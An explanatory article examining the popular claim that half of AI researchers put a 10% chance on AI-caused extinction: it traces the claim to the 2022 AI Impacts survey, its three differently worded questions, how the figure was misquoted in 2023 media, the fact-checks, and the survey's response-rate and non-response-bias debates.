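# The claim that half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of human extinction from AI

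## The 2022 survey and the answers behind the figure

The claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI) comes from a survey that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran in the summer of 2022. It spread widely in the spring of 2023 through "The AI Dilemma", a recorded talk by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, a campaigning non-profit. *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* (Sundin, 2023) quotes the version on Harris's website, in which half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that people will die out because of "their inability to control AI".

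AI Impacts asked researchers for probabilities in three differently worded questions, not whether they agreed with the claim. On one question, 48% of 559 people gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome labelled "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". On another, the median answer among 162 people was 10%. Either result could be reported as "half", but the questions covered different events and had different numbers of respondents.

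### The survey and its 2016 predecessor

The survey's full name is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, or ESPAI. Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led it four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. The 2016 edition went to people who had recently published at two of the main conferences in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. It asked them when machines would match humans at various kinds of work, and how good or bad the long-run result would be for humanity. The median respondent gave 5% to "extremely bad". (The median is the middle answer once all the answers stand in order of size.)

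AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated almost all of the 2016 questions. The team started from everyone who had published in 2021 at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) or the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), the same two conferences as before. It split these researchers at random between its own survey and one that another group was running, searched for the email addresses of its half, and wrote to about 4,271 people. By the time the survey closed on August 3, 17% of them (738 people) had answered at least part of it.

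To keep the questionnaire short, AI Impacts gave each person a random subset of the questions, so most questions have far fewer than 738 answers. People who had taken part in earlier surveys instead got the questions they had answered before, so that the team could follow the same individuals over time.

Some respondents also stopped partway. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025), a journal article on the 2022 and 2023 surveys, reports that 536 of the 738 respondents finished. This probably explains most of the gap between the 738 respondents and the 559 answers to the question about long-run impact, which was meant for everybody. Over 90% of those who saw any given question answered it.

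### What the three questions asked

The 48% comes from the overall-impact question, which asked respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) will exist at some point. AI Impacts defined HLMI as the stage at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone has adopted it. In aggregate, the 2022 respondents gave a 50% chance of reaching HLMI by about 2059, assuming science continued without major disruption.

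The question asked respondents to assume that HLMI would exist and to say how positive or negative they expected its overall impact on humanity to be in the long run. They divided 100% among five outcomes, two good, one neutral and two bad. The best was "extremely good", for which the survey gave fast-growing human flourishing as an example, and the worst was "extremely bad", for which the example was human extinction. Because extinction was only an example of the worst outcome, respondents could also include other disasters in that category.

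In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, the first write-up of the results, Grace (2022) explains that the degree of badness in the old question "seemed ambiguous in retrospect", so AI Impacts added two questions that explicitly mention extinction to the 2022 survey. It asked a random part of the sample one or the other.

In the general extinction question, respondents gave the probability that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The loss-of-control question covered the same two outcomes, but only when caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Neither question included a date or an instruction to assume HLMI.

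The results were as follows, with the numbers of answers from Grace and colleagues.

| Question | Event | Answers | Median | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall-impact | "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming HLMI | 559 | 5% | 48% |
| General extinction | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances | 149 | 5% | Under half |
| Loss-of-control | The same outcomes, from human inability to control AI | 162 | 10% | About half |

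The last two entries in the right-hand column follow from the medians. If the median of 149 answers was 5%, at least 75 people answered 5% or less, so at most 74 answered 10% or more. If the median was 10%, about half the group answered 10% or more.

### How a median of 5% goes with 48% at 10% or more

On the overall-impact question, the median respondent gave an "extremely bad" outcome a 5% chance, and nearly half of respondents gave it 10% or more. Both figures come from the same set of answers, though people sometimes take them for conflicting findings, one reassuring and one alarming.

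AI Impacts reports that 25% of the 559 respondents (about 140 people) answered zero and 48% (about 268) answered 10% or more. The other 150 or so gave a probability above zero but below 10%. When the answers are ranked from lowest to highest, the median is the 280th, which is near the top of this middle group and about a dozen places below the first 10% answer.

People asked for a probability tend to write round numbers, and few would naturally choose one between 5% and 10%, so the median can jump from one to the other. If about a dozen of the 559 respondents had answered 10% instead of 5%, AI Impacts would have reported a median of 10%, double the actual figure, with opinion in the field essentially unchanged. Grace similarly suggests that the medians of the two extinction questions may differ only because different people answered them and the middle of the distribution is close to the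 divide between 5% and 10%. The share of respondents who answered 10% or more is therefore steadier than the median and fair to quote, although it leaves out the fact that a quarter of respondents answered zero.

The "median 5%" is the probability that the middle respondent gave for a catastrophe. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) explicitly warns against another misreading, that 5% of researchers expect one. Similarly, the 48% are respondents who put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, and most of them may well expect a different outcome.

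The mean answer was 14%, almost three times the median, because a minority gave very high numbers. Sundin counted 50 people who put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 50% or higher. Their answers contribute more than four of the mean's 14 percentage points.

### Two sources for "half"

"Half of AI researchers" could refer to either of two results. One is the 48% on the overall-impact question, which 559 people answered and which gave extinction as the example of a bad outcome. The other is the median of 10% on the loss-of-control question, which 162 people answered and which covered extinction or permanent disempowerment.

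The popular wording matches the second. Harris's website named the inability to control AI as the cause, and that phrase occurs only in the loss-of-control question. What the website left out was disempowerment, the alternative that the question offered alongside extinction. Other versions dropped the cause as well. The physicist Max Tegmark, whom Sundin also quotes, wrote in *Time* of AI simply "causing human extinction", which is nearest in wording to the general extinction question, and there the median was 5%. (A narrower event cannot be likelier than the broader one that contains it, but separate random groups answered the two questions, so no respondent contradicted themselves.)

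The 48% figure also appears in If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, which keeps the survey's own label for the outcome, "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". It attributes the figure to a survey of 738 conference attendees, but the 738 respondents were people who had written conference papers, and 559 of them answered this question.

Critics of the claim counted the responses to the loss-of-control question. Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell for the figure that 81 people answered 10% or higher. Sundin gives the same figure, 81 out of 162, and points readers to Mitchell's article, so both writers may be repeating a single count. Weiss-Blatt objects that 81 people are a weak basis for a statement about "all AI researchers", and puts that group in the hundreds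 of thousands.

If exactly 81 of the 162 people answered 10% or more, the median would not normally be the 10% that AI Impacts reports. The usual convention for 162 answers is to order them from lowest to highest and average the 81st and 82nd. In this case the 81st would be below 10%. If it was 5% and the 82nd was 10%, for example, the median would be 7.5%. Since many people answered exactly 10%, a median of 10% would normally require at least 82 answers of 10% or more.

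The mismatch may have arisen because someone calculated 81 by halving 162, based on the reported median. The critics and AI Impacts may also have cleaned the raw answers differently, or AI Impacts' software may have taken the upper of the two middle values as the median. The discrepancy is unresolved, but AI Impacts has put the anonymised answers online, so a recount should settle it.

Of the 162 people who answered, 81 would be 50.0% and 82 would be 50.6%. That difference is much smaller than the ordinary sampling error, which is about eight percentage points in either direction for a share near one half with this many answers. "About half of those who answered" is a fair description of either count.

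### The hopeful half of the same answers

The overall-impact question also covered good outcomes, but the popular claim leaves out those answers. The table gives the 2022 results for all five outcomes, with the 2016 means for comparison.

| Long-run outcome of HLMI | Median, 2022 | Mean, 2022 | Mean, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 10% | 24% | 27% |
| On balance good | 20% | 26% | 30% |
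| More or less neutral | 15% | 18% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 17% | 14% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 14% | 9% |

The means better show how the group as a whole divided probability among the outcomes, since they add up to 100% apart from rounding. The medians add up to only 60% because the median respondent can differ from one outcome to the next, so the medians together may not match any one person's forecast.

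On average, respondents gave 50% to the two good outcomes and 31% to the two bad ones. Those with strong expectations also leaned toward good outcomes. Sundin reports that 110 of the 559 (20%) gave "extremely good" at least a 50% chance, while 50 (9%) gave "extremely bad" at least a 50% chance. AI Impacts also reports 9% for "extremely bad".

Sundin proposes, as a parody, the headline that AI researchers see a 50% chance of AI leading to paradise. The 50% appears to be the sum of the two favourable means. If so, the headline counts "on balance good" outcomes as paradise. This is a greater exaggeration than reading "extremely bad" as extinction, but of the same kind, and the parody works because both headlines draw on the same set of answers. Someone can think a good outcome more likely than a bad one and still put a 10% chance on disaster, and the question invited answers of that kind.

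Survey respondents were more pessimistic in 2022 than in 2016, although the best-known figure, the median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome, stayed at 5%. The mean probability of that outcome rose from 9% to 14%, and the share of respondents who gave it at least a 50% chance rose from 3% to 9%. The median probability of an "extremely good" outcome fell from 20% to 10%.

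## How the figure was popularized and misquoted

Sundin dates the spread of the claim to the end of 2022, a few months after AI Impacts published its results. Harris and Raskin then brought it to a mass audience with their talk "The AI Dilemma," which they gave on March 9, 2023, at a private gathering of technologists and decision-makers in San Francisco. The recording, the Center for Humane Technology's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), went up on YouTube on April 5 and drew more than 3.3 million views. The video's description links to AI Impacts' page on the survey, where viewers could have checked the figure.

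### The talk and the two essays

Near the start of the talk he gave with Raskin, Harris introduced the figure as "a stat that took me by surprise". In their version, half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that "humans go extinct from our inability to control AI". Harris compared this to boarding a plane after half of the engineers who built it had warned of a 10% chance that "everybody goes down", and added that "we are rapidly onboarding people onto this plane".

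The talk made the statistic famous, but the speakers then largely set extinction aside. Raskin described the scenario that worries many AI researchers most, in which a self-improving system kills everyone, and said this was a real concern but "not what we're here to talk about". The speakers spent most of the hour on more immediate harms, such as voice-cloning scams, mass manipulation and chatbots in apps that children use.

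On March 24 the Center released the talk as a podcast. The episode's page, *The AI Dilemma* (Center for Humane Technology, 2023), lists the figure first among its "Major Takeaways", in nearly the same words. The New York Times published an essay by Harris, Raskin and the historian Yuval Noah Harari the same day (Mollman, *A.I. is 'seizing the master key of civilization'*, Fortune, 2023).

The essay opened with the airplane comparison. Its sentence about the survey, quoted in a column in the South African technology magazine Stuff (2023), was more careful than the talk. The three wrote that "half of those surveyed" gave a 10% or greater chance to "human extinction (or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment)" from future AI systems. This wording includes disempowerment, which Harris had left out on stage, and refers only to the people surveyed, not to all AI researchers. But the essay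 also described those people as "over 700 top academics and researchers", a phrase that Techdirt quotes. More than 700 people took part in the survey, but only 162 answered the loss-of-control question. Participants qualified by publishing at a conference, which students also do, so they were not necessarily top academics.

The most accurate version that spring came from the television presenter Lester Holt, who interviewed Harris and Raskin for NBC Nightly News in March. *Video Link*, a transcript on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Holt telling viewers that "nearly half" of the AI researchers in a recent survey saw at least a 10% chance of "an extremely bad outcome like human extinction". Holt was citing the 48% figure from the overall-impact question, in nearly the survey's own wording. Raskin replied with the airplane comparison, which again changed the figure to 50% of the engineers.

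A month later, on April 25, Time published Max Tegmark's essay *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023), which replaced the airplane with an asteroid that half of all astronomers give at least a 10% chance of wiping out humanity. Tegmark made the survey claim twice, first about "half of AI researchers" and later about "half of all AI researchers". He linked to AI Impacts' page both times but did not mention disempowerment or loss of control.

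Other outlets picked up the line from the talk and the essays. Futurism repeated Tegmark's sentence. BroBible's *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct* quoted Harris correctly in the text but left the 10% out of the headline.

| Version (2023) | Whose view | The event | What changed from the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk, March 9 | "50% of AI researchers" | "humans go extinct from our inability to control AI" | Respondents became AI researchers in general; disempowerment disappeared |
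| New York Times essay, March 24 | Half of "over 700 top academics and researchers" | Extinction or similar disempowerment "from future AI systems" | 162 answers became over 700; conference authors became top academics; loss of control disappeared |
| NBC interview, March | "nearly half" of the researchers in a survey | "an extremely bad outcome like human extinction" | Little, though Holt left out the assumption that HLMI will exist |
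| Time essay, April 25 | "half of AI researchers", then "half of all AI researchers" | "causing human extinction" | Respondents became all AI researchers; disempowerment and loss of control disappeared |
| BroBible headline, April | "Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers" | AI "Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct" | The 10% disappeared |

Some of these changes are more serious than others. Leaving out the word "disempowerment" matters because none of the 2022 survey's three questions asked about extinction alone. Nobody knows how many respondents would have given extinction by itself a 10% chance, and some may have thought disempowerment much more likely than extinction.

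The "over 700" overstates the number of respondents behind the claim. Half of 700 is 350 people, but about 81 gave 10% or more on the loss-of-control question and about 268 on the overall-impact question. The BroBible headline sounds more alarming because it omits the 10%, but its literal meaning understates the result, since three quarters of those who answered the overall-impact question gave an extremely bad outcome a chance above zero.

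### The fact-checks

That spring, Melanie Mitchell was the first of three writers to examine the claim. She found the survey unconvincing in an article subtitled "Fact-checking a widespread claim", which Weiss-Blatt and Sundin both drew on. Weiss-Blatt called the claim false, mainly because so few people had answered the relevant questions, and asked the New York Times and Time to publish corrections.

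In a May 9 Warp News article, Sundin went through the quotations one by one. He found that "neither the denomination nor the number was correct" in Harari's "over 700 top academics". He also accused Harris, Tegmark and Harari of picking whichever extinction question had the higher median, 10% instead of 5%.

The complaints about "top academics", "over 700" and "all AI researchers" hold up. The charge that Harris picked the higher number is weaker. Sundin reports the medians and means from the overall-impact question but not the 48%. That figure came from more than three times as many people as answered the loss-of-control question, and it supports "nearly half" on its own. Harris could have quoted it and kept almost the same headline number, but would have had to say "extremely bad" instead of "extinct".

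The fact-checkers also made mistakes. Weiss-Blatt wrote that AI Impacts had contacted conference attendees, when it had contacted authors. Weiss-Blatt also quoted a sentence, apparently from the New York Times, without its words on disempowerment. Sundin wrote that twice as many respondents believed in a good outcome as in a bad one, but the counts behind this claim cover only the people who gave one of the two extreme outcomes at least a 50% chance, fewer than a third of the 559 respondents.

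The requests for corrections seem to have had little effect. Time's page with Tegmark's essay, last modified in August 2026, still has both sentences and no correction note. The Center's podcast page still had the original wording in March 2026. It is unclear whether the New York Times ever responded to Weiss-Blatt, and there is no sign that Harris, Raskin or Tegmark withdrew the claim.

### The airplane comparison

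The airplane comparison also drew objections, starting the day after the New York Times essay. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa (2023) called it "wildly misleading" in a Twitter thread, because flight safety rests on well-understood physics and plenty of data, while the AI estimates are "just made-up numbers". Sundin argued that the airplane did not exist even as a blueprint, because nobody knew how to build the superintelligent system that the risk presupposes. In Sundin's view, asking AI researchers about it was like asking the Wright brothers in 1903 about the dangers of a jumbo jet.

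Both objections are reasons not to treat the 10% as a measured risk. An aircraft engineer can base such a number on test results and crash records, but the survey respondents had nothing comparable. Neither objection is a reason to think the true risk is lower than 10%, because being unable to calculate a risk doesn't make it smaller.

The critics also did not mention that a passenger wants to know the chance of a crash *if the plane takes off*. Harris was quoting the loss-of-control question, for which respondents did not have to assume that HLMI would exist. Someone who doubted that anyone would ever build such machines could have given a low answer for that reason alone. The overall-impact question did require that assumption, so the comparison suits the 48% better than the figure Harris used. Most respondents had also not built "the plane" in any useful sense. They had written papers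 on machine learning, a field in which many people work on nothing like HLMI.

The comparison returned in September 2026, in a form that meets part of Sundin's objection. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety warning of a one-in-ten chance that "the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe", with no known way to make it safe. This plane does not exist yet, and the person giving the warning works for the company building it. The comparison no longer used the survey, and its odds came instead from individual researchers and executives, several of them at AI companies.

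### When the 5% became the headline

In January 2024 AI Impacts released the results of its 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents, and the press mostly quoted 5% rather than 10%. *Media*, a list of coverage on Grace's website, includes headlines from New Scientist, Semafor, Gizmodo and others about a "5% chance" of human extinction. The 5% is again a median. The Nature Briefing headline, "There's a 5% risk that AI will wipe out humanity", didn't mention researchers and presented their median estimate as fact. Like Tegmark, these headline writers left out disempowerment.

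IFLScience called the 5% a mean, but it was a median. The two can differ a lot on questions like these. On the 2022 overall-impact question, the mean was almost three times the median.

Business Insider wrote "only a 5% chance" in its headline. The word "only" is a matter of judgement. When IT Brew (2024) asked Grace whether the number was good or bad news, Grace replied, "I think it's totally bad news".

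A worse error, which AI Impacts had warned against in 2023, is to treat the median probability as a share of researchers and conclude that only around 5% of them see a high chance of extinction. Even if "high" means at least 50%, 9% of respondents to the 2022 question on overall impact gave a probability that high.

An accurate low figure can also mislead. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports a separate survey that asked researchers an open question about what worried them most. About 3% named existential threat, and the subtitle, "Our survey suggests not", treats this as an answer to the title's question. But a researcher who worries most about something else could still give extinction a 10% chance. The article itself says that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", and that a larger group worried about controlling or aligning future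 AI.

### Later use, and an accurate sentence

By 2025, reports of the figure varied in accuracy. The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* stayed close to the survey's wording, except in describing the sample. Grace's list of coverage includes a 2025 headline from The Times, "Experts predict AI will lead to the extinction of humanity". The article may have drawn on other sources, but the typical respondent in AI Impacts' surveys thought extinction unlikely.

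In its October 2025 FAQ, AI Impacts wrote that the median respondent gives advanced AI at least a 5% chance of causing extinction or something comparable. This summary drops the striking "half" and "10%", but it fits every version of the question in the 2023 survey. It also includes outcomes comparable to extinction, which most popular versions of the claim left out.

In 2026 the survey competed for attention with the individual odds that Axios collected and with a newer poll of AI researchers. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of "those questioned" in that poll wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. This result concerns support for a policy, but it would be easy to confuse with the older "half", which concerns a probability.

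An accurate quotation of the 2022 result has to say who answered, how many there were, what share of them gave what probability, and how the question described the event. It should also mention the assumption that HLMI will exist. For example, in a 2022 survey of researchers who had published at two machine learning conferences, 48% of the 559 who answered the question gave at least a 10% chance that machines able to outdo human workers at every task, assuming they will exist, would have an "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" long-run effect on humanity. A quotation that keeps Harris's phrase about the inability to control AI has to use the other result instead, a median of 10% among 162 people, and add "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" after "extinction".

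## Who answered, and whether they speak for the field

Harris and Tegmark presented the answers of a few hundred people as the view of AI researchers in general. This is justified only if the people who answered have roughly the same views as their colleagues. Sundin challenged that assumption in the article's subtitle by citing "a response rate of 4 percent" for the question behind the claim.

### The "4 percent response rate"

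Sundin calculated a figure of 3.8% by dividing the number of people who answered the loss-of-control question (162) by the number AI Impacts had contacted (4,271). But AI Impacts assigned its questions at random and most respondents never saw this one, so Sundin counted people who weren't shown the question as if they had declined to answer it.

The 162 people who answered this question were 22% of the 738 respondents, a share that mostly reflects how AI Impacts divided up the questions. Sundin also mentions this figure and calls it "still low". If all 4,271 people had taken the survey, and AI Impacts had divided up the questions in the same proportions, about 940 would have answered this one. Sundin's method would then give a response rate of 22%, even though nobody had refused the survey.

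Dividing up the respondents makes the result less precise, because it rests on 162 answers instead of 738. It doesn't bias the result, because the survey assigned the question at random.

Sundin's other figure, the 17% response rate, is a real weakness. The article doesn't mention that only 73% of the 2022 respondents finished the survey, which is also a weakness. If the people who quit were the ones who found the idea of extinction silly, the results would make researchers seem more worried than they are.

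In AI Impacts' October 2025 FAQ, Grace replies to this worry with figures from the 2023 survey, which 95% of respondents finished. The medians would still be 5% even if the 5% who didn't finish were the least concerned, and the least concerned 5% of the rest had skipped the extinction question. That is a good answer for 2023, but it doesn't cover the survey that produced the 10% figure.

The same worst case is different for 2022, when 179 of the 738 respondents did not answer the overall-impact question. If all 179 had answered below 10%, the share at 10% or more would have been 268 out of 738, or 36% instead of 48%. If they had all answered zero, the median would have been the answer that now ranks about 190th from the lowest out of 559, which is above zero but may be well below 5%. People also abandon surveys for reasons unrelated to their views, so the true effect was probably much smaller.

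### Sampling error and non-response bias

In an exchange with Sundin, Tegmark put the uncertainty on the 162 answers at "± 4 percent". That is one standard error, the typical distance between a random sample's result and the result for the whole group. For a share of one half, it is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 162), or 3.9 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is about twice that, 8 points. A 95% margin of 4 points would have been right for the overall-impact question, which had 559 answers.

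Both margins measure sampling error, which comes from chance in who is sampled and shrinks as the number of answers grows. More answers don't reduce non-response bias, so if worried researchers are more likely to take part, a survey ten times as large will overstate the field's worry by about as much, but with a smaller margin.

The 2022 numbers alone are not enough to rule out a very large bias. Of the 4,271 people contacted, about 268 gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, and 3,712 did not answer the question. The true share among everyone contacted could therefore be anywhere from about 6%, if none of those 3,712 shared the concern, to about 93%, if all of them did.

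Neither extreme is believable, so a moderate case is more useful. If the people who did not answer were half as likely as those who did to give 10% or more (24% instead of 48%), they would add about 891 people to the 268 respondents who gave that answer, and the true share would be about 27%. In that case, 23% of the researchers who put the risk at 10% or more would have answered the question, compared with 9% of the others, making the concerned group about two and a half times as likely to answer.

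In January 2024, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked how large the bias might be in numbers, in a comment under Grace's post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. He gave the example of concerned researchers being three times as likely to respond. The odds of being concerned among respondents equal the true odds multiplied by the ratio of the two response rates. In 2022 the odds among respondents were 48 to 52, or 0.92. Dividing by three gives 0.31, so the true share would be about 24%.

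The true share could be a quarter rather than half if concerned researchers were two and a half to three times as likely to answer as the others, which seems possible for a survey that openly advertised its subject. For the true share to be one in ten, they would have to be more than eight times as likely to answer, which is hard to imagine for any survey that strangers emailed to researchers.

A response rate of 17% is not unusual. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, with lower rates when more people were invited and often when they were specialists such as scientists. In the FAQ, Grace also cites a 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, which recruited people in a similar way and had a response rate of 4%. These comparisons help defend the survey against the charge of sloppy work, but they are little help in judging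 whether it is biased, because other surveys with low response rates may be biased too.

### The larger survey of 2023

AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023 with a much larger sample. It added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* to NeurIPS and ICML. It collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published at these six venues in 2022, and found email addresses for 92% of them. Grace and colleagues report that 1,607 of the 20,066 addresses failed. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%.

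AI Impacts tried to attract people who had no special interest in the subject. In a pilot with two random groups of about 1,000 people, it offered one group $50 and the other nothing. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts then offered everyone $50 for the survey, which took about 16 minutes. It announced the survey in advance, sent at least four reminders, and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress".

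The invitation was vague, but it named some of the researchers and their institutions and linked to earlier editions of the survey, which had been in the news all year. Someone who recognised the survey could guess that it would ask about extinction. Grace replies in the FAQ that the linked pages did not display extinction prominently, and that most people would not have known about the topic before opening the questionnaire.

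| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Publication venues | 2 | 6 |
| Respondents | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 17% | 15% |
| Respondents who finished | 73% | 95% |
| Answers to the overall-impact question | 559 | 2,704 |
| Gave "extremely bad" at least 10% | 48% | 38% |
| Mean for "extremely bad" | 14% | 9% |
| Median for "extremely bad" | 5% | 5% |

The share behind the popular claim fell by ten percentage points. The 95% margin on that difference is about 4.5 points, so sampling error alone probably doesn't explain the fall. The median stayed at 5% because many people still gave exactly that answer. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the mean probability of an "extremely good" outcome barely changed, at 23%, while the means for the three middle outcomes all rose.

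It's less clear why the share fell. Researchers may have changed their minds in a year when ChatGPT came out and AI risk became a subject of public debate, though one might have expected that to make them more worried. Or the 2022 survey may have had the bias its critics suspected, and the payments and higher completion rate may have removed some of it. But in that case, answers to the general extinction and loss-of-control questions should have fallen too, and they hardly changed.

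The four new venues are a third possible explanation for the fall. Grace and colleagues report that respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, 58% of the total, held very similar opinions to the full sample, but their detailed comparison covers forecasts of when AI will reach various milestones and leaves out how good or bad the outcome will be. If the new venues explained the whole fall, only about 24% of respondents from them would have given 10% or more, compared with an unchanged 48% from the old ones. A gap that large would be surprising between groups with such similar views on other questions.

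Whatever the cause, "half" no longer describes the answers to the overall-impact question. The newer, larger survey found 38%, with a sampling margin of about two points. Anyone quoting the 48% should say it dates from 2022.

### Who was missing in 2023

AI Impacts also compared the people who took part in 2023 with those who did not. It drew random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents and looked up public information about their gender, region, citations, employer and PhD start year.

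| Group | Participation | How their answers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Working in industry | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Same 5% median for "extremely bad" as in academia |
| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad |
| At least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted | 59% gave "extremely bad" at least 5%, against 58% of everyone |
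| In Asia | 84% as likely to respond as the average person contacted | Same 5% median for "extremely bad" |

(The published answers for Asia are from people who took their first degree there, which is not quite the same group.)

All four groups were underrepresented, but the table gives little reason to think this changed the result much. Only about one in ten of the people contacted were women, so even a clear difference in their views could not have moved the total far. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave higher answers than others on the direct extinction questions, so a fuller response from that group would have raised the result.

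The industry row matters most for a claim about the people who build AI, because companies build the most advanced systems, but the evidence on industry respondents is limited. Two groups can have the same median of 5% and still differ widely in the share who answered 10% or more, as the 2022 and 2023 respondents did.

A more basic limit is that AI Impacts could look up non-respondents' employers but not their views on AI. Two researchers with the same age, employer and citation count may react quite differently to an email about the future of AI.

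Some people who declined had strong views. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who read the questions in 2023 and refused to answer because many of them took what Dietterich called an "AI-doomer" perspective. The machine learning researcher Tim van Erven took part but later regretted it, so the sample also includes critics.

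In 2023, 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything, about 15% of those who opened it, so at most 492 did as Dietterich did. They could see no more than the first three pages, and human extinction appears only on the third. If all of them left in protest and would have answered below 10%, including them would lower the share who answered 10% or more from 38% to 32%. This limit doesn't cover people who recognised the survey from the invitation and never opened it.

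### Funders, friends and missing conferences

Other objections concern AI Impacts itself. Its funders include Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Scientific American also names Effective Altruism Funds. Several of its backers support effective altruism, a movement that tries to use money and effort where they do the most good and treats AI as a possible threat to human survival. Some researchers told the magazine they suspected a bias toward alarming results.

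In the FAQ, Grace replies that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so the team has little reason to please funders. Much of the money goes to the respondents. Grace argues that it would be odd to spend about $100,000 on reducing non-response bias and then feel obliged to the funder to reintroduce it. The team also registered its 2023 analysis plan in advance and published the anonymised answers, which makes it harder to distort the results afterwards. Funders may still influence which questions a survey asks, since a funder who worries about extinction is more likely to pay for a survey about it.

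A related worry is that AI Impacts belongs to the AI safety community and that its friends fill in the survey. Grace concedes that safety researchers are probably more likely to take part, and says a handful of people wrote to check that colleagues interested in safety had been invited. But only 10.3% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, the answer one would expect from a safety researcher. Even if every one of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, about 31% of the other respondents would have done so too.

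Grace had also varied the names and logos on the 2022 invitations, using combinations of Oxford, AI Impacts and two institutes known for their work on AI risk, or no logo. The logos all drew similar response rates, 8 to 9% before reminders. Grace changed other parts of the invitation at the same time and says this was not a careful experiment. Still, a logo that strongly attracted worried researchers would probably have drawn a noticeably higher response rate.

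Grace's best evidence comes from people with little interest in the subject. The survey asked how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The lowest answers were "very little" and "a little", and the survey's example of "a little" was having heard the subject come up in conversation a few times. Among respondents who gave either answer, the median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as among all respondents. People who have hardly thought about a topic are unlikely to spend a quarter of an hour on a survey because of it, so enthusiasts can't be the reason the median is 5%.

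This is a strong argument for the median but a weaker one for the popular claim, which depends on the share of respondents who answered 10% or more. The median was 9% among respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject, so interest and concern go together to some degree. Grace and colleagues point out that thinking about the risk may make people worry, or worried people may think about it more.

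Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, raised two other objections in Scientific American. She had ignored the invitation, as she generally does when strangers email to ask for more work, and guessed that people with less email would be more likely to answer, "so more junior people". The citation figures support her guess about who answered. AI Impacts replies that seniority made little difference to the answers, which is true when seniority is measured by citations. Among respondents with at least 10,000 citations, 56% gave "extremely bad" a chance of 5% or more, compared with 58% of all respondents. Time in the field made more of a difference, with the share falling to 48% among people with at least 20 years in their current field.

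Mitchell also objects that AI Impacts left out the main conferences on AI and ethics, such as the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. Grace doesn't reply to this directly in the FAQ, but explains that NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are the top machine learning conferences and that AAAI and IJCAI cover a wider range of AI topics. That is a sensible way to define researchers who advance the technology, but it leaves out many people who study its effects on society, and readers can't tell this from a headline about "AI researchers". Nobody knows how including them would affect the 38%. They might put less weight on extinction, or they might be more pessimistic about the long run for other reasons.

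### A better test, and the 2024 survey

A more direct way to measure non-response bias would be to get answers from people who normally refuse. One commenter on Grace's 2024 post proposed inviting a random sample of about 4,000 researchers and paying each of them much more, perhaps $100. If the response rate rose sharply and the share of respondents who put the chance of extinction at 10% or more stayed the same, the bias would have to be small. If the share fell as the response rate rose, the size of the fall would help estimate how the remaining non-respondents would have answered. Grace says in the FAQ that AI Impacts could still run a similar test by paying some respondents far more than $50.

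In the 2024 survey, AI Impacts provided a link where people who declined to take part could explain why. Out of tens of thousands of people, 12 used it. Two of them said they declined partly to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as drawing attention to long-term risks at the expense of present ones. Grace doubts that such motives are common, but 12 replies are far too few to tell.

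The 2024 survey results would show whether the drop to 38% lasted. AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer data in July 2025, in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied that the results should be out soon. The same statement appeared in the FAQ that October. In January 2026 the FAQ was still the newest post on AI Impacts' blog, and the results do not seem to have appeared since.

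## What the questions measured, and how other estimates compare

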